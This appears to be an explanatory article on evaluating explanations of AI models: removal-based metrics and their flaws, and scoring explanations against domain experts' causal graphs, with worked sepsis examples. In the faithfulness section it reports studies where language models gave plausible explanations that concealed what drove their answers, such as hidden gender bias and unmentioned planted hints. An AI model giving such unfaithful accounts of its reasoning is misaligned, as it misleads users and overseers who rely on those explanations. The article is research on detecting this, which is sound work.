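# Using domain experts' causal knowledge to judge explanations of AI models

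## What is an explanation of a model, and what would a correct one be?

An explanation of a machine-learning model is an account of what led the model to a particular output. Modern models compute their outputs using millions of learned numbers, and no one can read the reason for an output directly from those numbers. Researchers have therefore developed explanation methods, which produce claims about which inputs, concepts or steps led to an output. Checking these claims is harder than producing them. One approach is to compare them with the knowledge of specialists in the field where the model is used, who often already know what causes what.

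Sepsis is a useful running example. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) gives the consensus definition of sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction that arises when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. It reviews 75 studies of AI models that predict outcomes for adult intensive-care patients with sepsis, and 64 of those studies reported some kind of explanation. Suppose a related model takes a patient's record (age, temperature, heart rate, laboratory results) and returns the probability that the patient will develop sepsis within 12 hours. For one patient it returns 0.65, and the physician on duty wants to know why.

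### Three kinds of explanation

A feature attribution answers with numbers, one for each input. In the formal definition of Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, a record with D inputs gets a list of D numbers, each an estimate of how important that input was for this one prediction. SHAP, a widely used method, makes the numbers add up. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* gives the sum for a sepsis detector:

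f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the model's output for the record x, φ₀ is its average output over a reference set of patients, and each other φ is the contribution of one input. To calculate an input's contribution, SHAP adds that input to every possible subset of the other inputs and takes a weighted average of the resulting changes in output.

Suppose the record held only two inputs, temperature and lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen). The model's average output is 0.15. With lactate alone the output is 0.45, with temperature alone it is 0.25, and with both it is 0.65. Lactate raises the output by 0.30 if it is added first and by 0.40 if it is added second, so its contribution is the average, 0.35. Temperature raises it by 0.10 or 0.20, so its contribution is 0.15. The average output and the two contributions sum to 0.65. Published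 explanations take much the same form. In *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis*, a model estimated one patient's risk of death at 0.84, and SHAP assigned 0.31 of that to the ratio between two blood proteins, C-reactive protein and albumin.

Attributions work less well when the input is prose. If a model reads a nurse's note, a number for every word is not much use to a physician, and fever may appear as "39.2", "febrile" or "burning up". A concept-based explanation gives a number to a concept such as fever or age, however the text expresses it. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) contrast concept-based explanations with explanations based on tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, and argue that concepts suit the people who have to act on a decision.

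The third kind is free text written by a large language model. It sometimes takes the form of a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps that comes before the answer. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) compares two free-text explanations of a correct sepsis prediction. One cites the patient's age of 37 and visible distress, and the other cites a temperature of 102°F, a raised heart rate and a positive result on SIRS, a bedside checklist for body-wide inflammation. Free text doesn't score the importance of each factor, so a reader has to infer it. Readers also draw conclusions from what the text omits, so someone who reads only about temperature and heart rate will conclude that the patient's sex played no part.

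Although these explanations differ, each is a claim that some factor influenced the output. Such claims are causal, and there is a standard notation for them.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. Four clinical variables are enough to show the vocabulary:

- age → infection
- age → organ dysfunction
- infection → organ dysfunction
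- organ dysfunction → lactate

The variables are scores for the patient's age, the severity of the infection, the degree of organ failure and the lactate level. The graph greatly simplifies the medicine, but the direction of its last arrow matches *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, whose small example network treats fever, lactate and two other laboratory values as signs that depend on sepsis.

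A variable at the tail of an arrow is a parent of the variable at its head. Infection is a parent of organ dysfunction. It is also an ancestor of lactate, because a chain of arrows leads from infection to lactate. The arrows never form a loop, so no variable is its own ancestor. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, a tutorial on these diagrams, points out that whoever draws a graph also makes a claim by leaving an arrow out. This graph has no arrow from age to lactate, so whoever drew it is claiming that age affects lactate only through infection and organ dysfunction.

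Age is a confounder of infection and organ dysfunction, meaning a common cause of both. Even if infections did no harm to organs, the two would tend to occur together, because older patients would have more of each. Infection is a mediator between age and organ dysfunction, meaning it passes on some of age's effect. Age's direct effect runs along the single arrow from age to organ dysfunction, and its total effect also includes the route through infection.

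A graph shows which variables matter to which, but not how much. A structural causal model adds that by giving each variable an equation in terms of its parents and a noise term, which stands for everything outside the diagram. Bulbulia leaves the functions unspecified. With straight lines and invented numbers, and every score measured from its average, they might be:

- age = noise
- infection = 0.5 × age + noise
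- organ dysfunction = 0.3 × age + 0.8 × infection + noise
- lactate = 0.6 × organ dysfunction + noise

The direct effect of age on organ dysfunction is 0.3. The route through infection contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the total effect is 0.7.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, as an experimenter would. It is written do(infection = 1), and it replaces the equation for infection with the value 1, so age no longer affects how severe the infection is. This differs from selecting patients whose infection score is already 1, because those patients are older than average. If age and infection both have a standard deviation of 1, patients one point higher on infection are on average 0.95 points higher on organ dysfunction. Raising infection by one point through intervention adds only 0.8, and the remaining 0.15 is due to confounding by age.

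A counterfactual concerns a single case, such as what a particular patient's organ dysfunction would have been with a milder infection. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this framework, gave a three-step procedure for evaluating counterfactuals. For example, a patient might have an age score of 1, an infection score of 2 and an organ dysfunction score of 2.4.

1. Work out the patient's noise. The equation predicts 0.3 + 1.6 = 1.9, so the noise term is 0.5.
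2. Intervene, and set infection to 0.
3. Recompute with the same noise. Organ dysfunction would have been 0.3 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.8.

Nobody can observe that 0.8, because the patient had the infection. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Models are more obliging than patients, since anyone with access can run one a second time on an altered record. Toker and colleagues build their definition of a correct explanation on this. The effect of a concept in one case is the model's output on the counterfactual text minus its output on the original text. For the average effect they compare the expected output under two interventions:

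effect of changing C from c to c′ = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

Researchers still differ over which counterfactual to use. When Toker and colleagues change a concept, they also update the concepts downstream of it in the graph before a language model writes the new text, so making a patient older may also make the infection worse. This measures the concept's total effect. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, change one concept and hold every other fixed, which measures its direct effect. In the example, age has a total effect of 0.7 and a direct effect of 0.3. An explanation that gives either number could be correct, depending on which effect it was supposed to report.

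### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model did and plausible if it matches what people expect, and both are matters of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made this distinction standard in language research and warned against conflating the two. They argued that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Readers have less reason to doubt such an explanation than one that seems odd.

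Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to work as a nurse. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Traits and skills came up in 85% of its explanations, age in 62%, and gender in none. The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else in the question. If the explanations had been faithful, the model would still have chosen the 26-year-old, now a man, more often. Instead it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and again none of its explanations mentioned gender. The explanations seemed reasonable, but they all left out gender, which had affected the model's choices.

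Newer models have shown the same fault on medical questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and added a line naming a wrong option as correct. The models followed the false hint in 74% to 85% of cases. Explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's did about half the time.

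Plausible reasons are also easy to produce. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six language models each of 150 medical questions ten times and had them list the key clinical factors behind every answer. The answers were fairly stable, with the most common one making up 73% to 96% of a model's runs on average, but the factors cited in two runs of the same model overlapped by at most 14% on average. Some of that difference may be a matter of wording, but it is hard to believe that every list describes what the model did.

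Expert alignment is a narrower version of plausibility that measures how well an explanation's claims match what domain experts, rather than people in general, consider relevant. Havaldar and colleagues, who use the term, include among their criteria for sepsis that age over 65 makes rapid progression and death more likely. The explanation based on an age of 37 scores badly by that standard, even if the model did rely on the patient's age.

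To score an explanation for faithfulness, we would need a reference answer that lists what in the model's computation produced the output. No such answer exists for ordinary models on ordinary data. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, says this is because writing one would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, which is what the explanation was meant to provide.

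Rerunning a model on changed inputs can support an explanation without establishing that it is correct. Removal-based metrics delete the inputs an explanation names and measure how the output changes, but the deletion itself makes the input unusual. Editing the input disrupts it less. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". This is strong evidence that the names caused the error. Yet even after running 5 to 15 such experiments on each behaviour, the team declined to treat the resulting explanations as ground truth, because many were probably partly wrong or missed an important cause. Evaluators therefore have to rely on indirect measures, and *Enhancing Understanding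 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that the results of these measures can vary between tasks and models.

### The proposal

When experts already know the causal structure of a field, they can draw a causal graph of the variables in a model's task. An evaluator then treats the graph as the correct answer and scores an explanation by how closely the influences it lists match those in the graph.

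*Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) is an early example of judging explanations against a causal model. It compares explanations that give the smallest input change that would have produced a different prediction with counterfactuals from a structural causal model of the process behind the data, and finds that the two conflict. The causal model was fully known in that test, but in a hospital it would have to come from clinicians, who can supply at least the graph. *Central venous catheter infections* used 11 interviews and a workshop with 17 participants to build a 30-variable graph of how catheters lead to bloodstream infections. Such a graph can be used to judge any number of explanations without access to the AI model's internals.

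An expert's causal graph describes the disease, not the model, which may well rely on lactate even though lactate is a consequence of organ dysfunction. The online catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, makes a related distinction between reference answers that follow from how the data came about, which can test faithfulness, and those that rest on human judgment, which test plausibility. An expert graph partly fits both categories because it is a human judgment about how the data came about.

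The proposal raises three doubts. The first is whether the experts are right. *Investigating causal pathways in severe falciparum malaria* relied on expert knowledge for its causal diagram and called the work "a subjective exercise". The second is what to do when experts disagree. Bulbulia advises investigators to publish several graphs when the right one is in dispute. This is sound practice in epidemiology, but the same explanation may then score differently against each graph. The third is whether the method works for large models. A sepsis detector has a fixed list of inputs that someone can match to the variables in a graph, but a large language model accepts any text and its explanations are sentences. Someone must therefore first decide which variables those sentences are about, and for most questions people ask such a model, no expert has drawn a graph.

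## What goes wrong when explanations are scored by removing inputs?

Removal-based metrics delete the inputs an explanation names and measure how much the model's output changes, so they need no experts. *RISE* (2018), which proposed two of the best-known metrics of this kind, defended leaving people out of the evaluation on the grounds that an explanation is meant to recover how the model reached its decision, and human opinion cannot settle that. Dembinsky and colleagues add that automatic metrics save time and money, and that people who see a surprising explanation cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

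A strong argument for scoring explanations by removing inputs is that it can reveal what a model relies on even when experts wouldn't expect it. Suppose a sepsis detector has learned to rely on the patient's ward code. Few clinicians would draw an arrow from ward code to sepsis, so an explanation that mentioned it would score badly against an expert's causal graph, even if the explanation were correct. Deleting the ward code and rerunning the model could reveal the dependence in seconds. However, the deletion itself causes problems.

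### Deletion, insertion and fidelity

To draw a deletion curve, the evaluator works through four steps:

1. Rank the inputs by the numbers the explanation gives them, highest first.
2. Remove the top input, run the model and record the probability it now gives to its original prediction.
3. Remove the next input, and continue until none are left.
4. Plot the probabilities and measure the area under the curve.

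If the explanation ranks the important inputs first, the probability falls early and the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts from an empty input (for a photograph, usually a blurred copy) and restores the inputs in the same order, so a large area is better.

The two-input sepsis detector from the previous section outputs 0.65 with both lactate and temperature, 0.45 with lactate alone, 0.25 with temperature alone and 0.15 with neither. An explanation that ranks lactate first has a deletion curve of 0.65, 0.25, 0.15. Joining the points with straight lines and setting the total width to 1 gives an area of 0.325. Ranking temperature first gives 0.65, 0.45, 0.15 and an area of 0.425, which is worse. On insertion the two areas swap, but a larger area is better there, so ranking lactate first scores better again. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion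 area from the insertion area to get a single score, which is 0.10 for lactate first and −0.10 for temperature first. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) notes that these tests compare only rankings. An explanation that credited lactate with 0.35 and one that credited it with 35 would score the same, provided both ranked it first.

Fidelity metrics remove or keep the named inputs all at once. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the two standard formulas. If f(x) is the model's output and R is the set of inputs the explanation names, then:

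comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the named inputs lowered the output, and low sufficiency is good because it means that those inputs alone were enough to preserve it. An explanation that names only lactate has a comprehensiveness of 0.65 − 0.25 = 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20. For an explanation that names only temperature, comprehensiveness is 0.20 and sufficiency is 0.40.

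Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, use close relatives of these formulas for graph neural networks, which are models that take a network as input, such as a molecule made of atoms and bonds. With p for the probability the model gives to the true label, and N cases:

fidelity+ = (1/N) × Σ |p(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ without Rᵢ)|

fidelity− = (1/N) × Σ |p(xᵢ) − p(Rᵢ alone)|

The vertical bars discard the sign, so a removal that raises the probability counts as much as one that lowers it.

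### When either of two inputs is enough

For example, an alarm might output 1 if a patient has a fever or a fast heart rate, and 0 otherwise. If a patient has both, the output stays at 1 when the evaluator removes either one. An explanation that names only the fever or only the heart rate therefore has a comprehensiveness of 1 − 1 = 0. An explanation that names only the patient's bed number, which the alarm ignores, also scores 0. An explanation must name both the fever and the heart rate to score 1.

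*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) used a small network with this behaviour to show that changing one input at a time can understate its importance. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) constructed similar cases and treated equal credit for both features as the correct answer. SHAP gives A and B equal credit here. A adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its average contribution is 0.5, and the same is true of B.

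Sufficiency fixes the scoring in this case, since A alone keeps the output at 1 and the bed number alone does not. It fails when the alarm needs both signs, because A alone then gives 0 and an explanation that names A scores as badly as one that names the bed number. Using both metrics is better than using either alone, but an evaluator who sees them conflict still has to work out why.

Redundancy also affects tests of language models' written reasoning. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined a metric that removes steps from a model's reasoning and scores the reasoning higher the more the answer depends on them. Reasoning that led to a correct answer and that human annotators had judged faithful scored 0.230 on average, while the three other groups scored between 0.371 and 0.405. The metric was therefore worse than chance at picking out faithful reasoning, plausibly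 because a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step. The annotators may be wrong about what the model did, but the paper also cites a causal test in which prominent metrics often failed to beat random baselines.

### What takes the place of a removed value

Most models cannot accept a record with a hole in it, so the evaluator has to put something in the gap. Take a simple risk score:

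risk = 0.01 × age + 0.05 × lactate

The patient is 60 and has a lactate level of 4, so the risk is 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80. One explanation names age as the main reason and another names lactate. The average patient is 55 and has a lactate level of 2.

| Removed input | Fall in risk if zero replaces it | Fall in risk if the average replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Lactate | 0.20 | 0.10 |

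If the removed inputs are replaced with zeros, the explanation that names age scores much higher. Replacing them with averages puts the explanation that names lactate ahead, even though the model and the explanations haven't changed. Using zeros amounts to comparing this patient with a newborn who has no lactate. Comparing the patient with a typical one, as the averages do, makes more sense in a hospital, but the metric doesn't require it.

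Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear models in general, which explanation methods score best depends on what replaces the removed inputs. When the replacement is zero, the methods with the best possible deletion score rank each input by its multiplier times its value. When the evaluator adds random noise instead, the best methods rank inputs by the multiplier alone. They also tested more than 15 methods on an image classifier with 11 replacement schemes, and the deletion ranking of the methods changed with the scheme. Someone promoting a particular method could therefore choose a scheme that ranks it higher.

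Rankings sometimes hold up better than this. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tested explanations from language models that recommend financial advisers by replacing one item in a client's profile with "unknown" or a nearby value. The size of the effect depended on the replacement, but items that the explanations ranked higher tended to have larger effects with both kinds of replacement. This is some support for using the order and ignoring the magnitudes.

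### Inputs unlike the training data

The linear score applies the same rule to a lactate of 0 as to any other value, but a neural network may not. It has learned to respond to inputs like those in its training data, and a living patient with no lactate, or a photograph with a grey square in the middle, may be out-of-distribution, meaning far from anything in that data. When the output changes, part of the change may come from the lost information and part from the input being out-of-distribution, and the metric measures only the total.

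The second part can be large. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) points out that altering even randomly chosen pixels changes a classifier's predictions. Picard and colleagues found that classifiers often made confident predictions about images made up entirely of replacement values. They also found that about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, because insertion starts from an image with almost everything missing. Insertion rankings were more stable than deletion rankings across replacement schemes, but this may largely reflect how quickly each explanation's insertion order produces an image resembling the training data.

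Amara and colleagues showed that removing inputs can badly distort a fidelity score. They tested explanation methods on six datasets, five of which had a reference answer listing the connections that ought to matter. They also scored the reference answer itself, the reference answer reversed, and a random ranking. In four of the five datasets, the reference answer scored only about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is best. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the reversed answer scored highest by a wide margin. For molecules, fragments responsible for toxicity, when shown alone, resembled non-toxic molecules in the model's internal representation. As the researchers acknowledge, the low scores are still ambiguous, because the model's predictions may be unreliable on isolated fragments, or the model may have used something other than what the reference answer lists.

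### Repairs and their costs

One fix is to replace the removed input with something realistic. *H-Sets* (2026) uses a metric called ROAD, which replaces each removed pixel with a simple estimate plus a little noise. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* uses an image generator to paint over the removed region. Somebody then has to check the generator too, and having it fill in isolated pixels instead of whole patches takes it outside its training distribution.

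Filling the gap with realistic content can also put back the information that the evaluator meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies huskies by the snow behind them. When the evaluator removes the snow, the generator paints in more because the rest of the image shows a dog in a winter scene. The same could happen with a medical record. If a program estimates a missing lactate value from signs of organ failure elsewhere in the record, it will restore a high value, so the model's output will barely change and lactate will seem unimportant.

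Picard and colleagues found this trade-off in every standard replacement they tried, where removing more information made the image more unusual for the model. They proposed using an artificial image instead, optimised for each model to produce no activity in that model's penultimate layer. This improved the trade-off but didn't eliminate it, and it requires access to the model's internals.

For models that read scanned documents, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, used a less demanding method to choose what to put in place of removed input. They removed between 10% and 80% of the input at random, tried several replacements, and kept the one that reduced the model's accuracy least. They reasoned that every replacement removes information, so any extra loss of accuracy probably comes from the strangeness of the altered input. Picard's trade-off weakens that argument,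 because a replacement may also do less harm by leaving more information in place.

The more thorough repair is to let the model get used to inputs with parts missing. In remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues introduced, the evaluator:

1. computes an explanation for every example in the dataset, including the training examples;
2. removes the highest-ranked inputs from each example;
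3. trains a new model on the reduced data;
4. measures the new model's accuracy on reduced test examples.

A large loss of accuracy after removing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest is supposed to mean that the explanation found the important inputs. By this standard, many popular explanation methods did no better than ranking inputs at random.

Amara and colleagues adapted the idea to graphs. They fine-tuned the existing model, continuing its training for a while on the reduced graphs, instead of training a new one from scratch. Their score after removing a fraction t of the top-ranked connections is GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy. On an artificial dataset where the correct answer was a small pattern in the graph, accuracy without fine-tuning fell for all three artificial explanations, even the upside-down one. After fine-tuning, accuracy did not fall for the upside-down explanation,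 but it fell sharply for the reference answer once 10% of the connections were removed. Fine-tuning therefore removed most of the distortion.

When Amara and colleagues tested real explanation methods, several well-known ones, including Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, did no better than a random ranking. But on every dataset with a reference answer except one, a random ranking did about as much damage as the reference answer. They attribute this to correlations between connections. Because the test barely separates the right answer from a random one, it gives weak evidence against methods that score no better than random.

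Retraining also makes the test measure what information the data contain instead of which inputs the original model used. If a model uses only input A, and input B carries the same information, a correct explanation names A. Once the evaluator removes A and retrains, the new model learns to use B and loses no accuracy, so the correct explanation scores badly.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, identified a less obvious source of leftover information. A classifier for cats and foxes might count pointed ears towards "fox". The ears then get a high score in fox photographs, so the evaluator removes them there, but they stay in cat photographs because their score is negative. Pointed ears now appear only in photographs of cats, so the new model can use them to recognise cats perfectly, and accuracy stays high even though the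 explanations were right.

To address this, they keep the highest-ranked inputs, remove the rest, and measure how much accuracy remains. To save computing time, they fine-tune only the model's last layer, on a tenth of the data for a tenth of the usual training time, which makes the test about 100 times faster than full retraining. It still takes far more computing time than a deletion curve, which took Saifullah and colleagues about three seconds per prediction on document classification.

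On three small image datasets, the new test ranked Integrated Gradients above two simpler methods, as Cai and colleagues had expected from theory. They took this as a sign that the test works. But when they applied it to a larger model, Integrated Gradients did no better than random, and they blamed the explanation method. Both readings may be correct, but without a reference answer, they cannot consistently use agreement with the theory as evidence for the test and then trust the test over the theory when the two disagree.

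### Do the metrics agree?

Saifullah and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison, with 13 explanation methods, 17 metrics, eight document datasets and four models. Several removal-based metrics, including sufficiency and the area over the deletion curve, ranked the methods in much the same order. Two others, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with any of the rest. Monotonicity requires the output to change steadily in one direction as the evaluator works through the inputs. Even slight noise breaks this pattern, so the score was usually 0.

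The agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because all the metrics that needed a replacement value used the same ones as the explanation methods. The study therefore could not show whether different values would change the rankings. Occlusion, the best method overall, covers part of the input with those replacement values and records the change in output, which is nearly what the metrics do. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) had already found that an explanation method's ranking depends on how closely its mechanism resembles the metric's. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports a related bias in images, where the deletion metric favours sharply focused explanations and the insertion metric favours spread-out ones.

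Shanklin and colleagues constructed a case in which a different explanation scores best on each of three metrics: sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. The model has four inputs and an output of 20, and restoring an input never lowers the output. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each of the three explanations gives every input a number. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two inputs with the highest numbers. Infidelity is the average squared difference between an input's number and the fall in output when the evaluator removes that input.

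| Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing each input on its own, but comes last on the other two metrics. The scores differ because the inputs interact, so the effect of removing two of them is not the sum of the separate effects, and because each metric tests a different claim about the model, not because of measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to justify their choice of metric by what the explanation is for. A physician needs comprehensiveness to find out whether the sepsis alarm would have sounded without the lactate result, and sufficiency to find out whether that result alone would have set it off.

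## How is an explanation scored against a causal graph?

Scoring an explanation against a causal graph involves no deletions. The evaluator writes down what a correct explanation would contain and compares the real one with it. There are five steps:

1. Fix the list of variables, including the outcome that the model predicts.
2. Obtain a causal graph of those variables.
3. Derive a reference answer from the graph.
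4. Translate the explanation into claims about the same variables.
5. Compute a score.

The DFKI catalogue already describes similar scores for models simple enough to read, such as decision trees and small networks whose parameters a researcher set by hand. For those models, the reference answer is the model's own reasoning. When the reference answer comes from a causal graph instead, most of the difficulty is in the steps before scoring.

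### From a graph to a reference answer

Suppose a model predicts a risk score for hospital patients, and clinicians have drawn a graph with four variables: dehydration (X), kidney damage (M), the risk score (Y) and dryness of the mouth (Z). With straight lines and invented numbers, the arrows are:

- X → M: one more point of dehydration adds 2 points of kidney damage
- M → Y: one more point of kidney damage adds 1.5 points of risk
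- X → Y: one more point of dehydration also adds 0.5 points of risk directly
- X → Z: one more point of dehydration adds 1 point of dryness

No arrow runs from Z to Y. Patients with dry mouths tend to have higher risk because dehydration causes both, but moistening a patient's mouth would not lower the risk.

Graphs can come from sources other than clinicians. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, took one of their graphs from a curated database of gene regulation. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, learned theirs from data, using an algorithm that removes the connection between two variables if they are independent once it accounts for other variables.

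The reference answer follows by arithmetic from the graph and its numbers, as it did for age in the sepsis example. Dehydration affects the risk score directly (0.5) and through the kidneys (2 × 1.5 = 3), so its total effect is 3.5.

| Variable | Direct effect on Y | Total effect on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Dehydration (X) | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Kidney damage (M) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Dry mouth (Z) | 0 | 0 |

Kidney damage has the largest direct effect, while dehydration has the largest total effect. An explanation that ranks kidney damage first is therefore correct only for direct effects, so a benchmark has to specify which type of effect it uses.

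Some explanation methods can address only one of these questions. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) splits each input's contribution into a direct and an indirect part, and notes that marginal Shapley values, which ignore dependence between inputs, "can only represent direct effects". Scoring marginal Shapley values against total effects penalizes them for leaving out indirect effects, which they cannot represent. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) requires an attribution to capture both parts.

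Whether an effect is direct also depends on which variables are listed. If the clinicians had left out kidney damage, the graph would have a single arrow from dehydration to risk, with a direct effect of 3.5. The list should therefore match the model's inputs.

The evaluator then has to translate the explanation into claims about the graph's variables. For a feature attribution, this includes deciding how large a feature's score must be for the feature to count as a claimed cause. Free text is harder to match to variables, and Havaldar and colleagues use written criteria instead of a graph at this step.

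### Names, signs and order

Consider two explanations of the same model. Explanation A gives kidney damage 1.6, dehydration 0.6 and dry mouth 0.3. Explanation B gives dehydration 3.3, kidney damage 1.4 and dry mouth 0.

The simplest scores check only which causes an explanation names:

precision = real causes named / all variables named

recall = real causes named / all real causes

If any number other than 0 counts as naming a cause, A names three variables, two of them real causes, so its precision is 0.67 and its recall is 1. B scores 1 on both. If a variable instead needs at least 0.5 to count, A no longer names dry mouth and its precision rises to 1. With a cutoff of 1, A names only kidney damage and its recall falls to 0.5.

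Other scores take account of signs and order. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists about what makes two explanations of the same prediction disagree. Most of them looked at which inputs came top (21 of 25), whether each raised or lowered the output (19) and what order they came in (18). The paper turned these answers into formulas for comparing the k highest-ranked inputs of two explanations, ignoring signs when it ranks them:

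feature agreement = inputs in both lists / k

sign agreement = inputs in both lists with the same sign / k

rank agreement = inputs in both lists at the same position / k

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, adopted these formulas as measures of faithfulness, which puts a reference answer in place of the second explanation. Spearman's rank correlation compares the whole order instead of the top few. With n variables, and d for the difference between a variable's positions in the two rankings, it is:

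rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

It equals 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Finally, an evaluator can measure the error in effect size, for instance as the average absolute difference between the explanation's numbers and the reference effects:

mean absolute error = (1/n) × Σ |φᵢ − effectᵢ|

The two explanations score as follows, with k = 2 for the agreement scores:

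| Score | A, direct effects | A, total effects | B, direct effects | B, total effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign agreement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.17 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

A does well on direct effects and B on total effects. Precision and recall fail to show this difference only because dehydration has its own arrow to the risk score. Without that arrow, kidney damage would be the only direct cause, and B's precision on direct effects would fall to 0.5.

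The choice of k needs care too. With k = 3 in this example, every explanation would have a feature agreement of 1, because there are only three variables. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* used k = 5 on a criminal-justice dataset with seven inputs. Any two lists of five out of seven share at least three inputs, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6, and it would average about 0.71 for two random rankings.

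### Sizes of effects

An error in effect size is meaningful only if the explanation and the reference use the same kind of number. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 24 thought that importance values from different explanation methods are not directly comparable. Attributions and causal effects are even less comparable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a reference set of inputs, and that these can be interpreted as causal only under assumptions researchers rarely state.

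Even with a perfectly known causal model, the two can differ. Take a patient with a dehydration score of 1 and a kidney damage score of 3, which is one point more than the dehydration accounts for. The patient's risk is 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 3 = 5, compared with 0 for a patient who scores 0 on everything. There are at least three ways to divide up those 5 points:

| What each variable gets credit for | Dehydration | Kidney damage | Sum |
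|---|---|---|---|
| Its direct effect | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Its total effect | 3.5 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Whatever began with it | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

The total effects add up to 8 because both include the 3 points of risk that dehydration caused by damaging the kidneys. An attribution method such as SHAP cannot match them because its numbers have to add up to the change in output. The table also shows that causes can rank differently in a single case than in the population. Dehydration has the larger total effect per point, but kidney damage ranks first for this patient because there is so much of it.

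Michiels and colleagues compare only rankings for this reason. Their reference answer for an input is its total effect in one case:

effect of Xᵢ = E[F | do(Xᵢ = xᵢ), other roots] − E[F | do(Xᵢ = bᵢ), other roots]

F is the model's output, xᵢ the input's actual value and bᵢ its baseline value. The roots are the variables with no parents in the graph, and the calculation keeps the others at their actual values. The proposed explanation method credits each variable with the effects that began with it, as in the last row of the table. On artificial data, its ranking of the root variables correlated almost perfectly with the reference, while integrated gradients, which ignores the graph, did much worse. This is weak evidence against integrated gradients, because the new method was given the true causal equations and using them raised its score against the reference.

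In their test on real immune cells, some of which had received the signalling protein interferon-beta, the best method depended on the reference. The new method did best when the reference was a list of the regulators that respond to interferon. Integrated gradients and a version of SHAP did better when it was a list of the genes whose activity differed most between treated and untreated cells. Both lists are valid, since a biologist looking for a drug target may want the regulators, while one looking for a diagnostic marker may prefer the genes that changed most.

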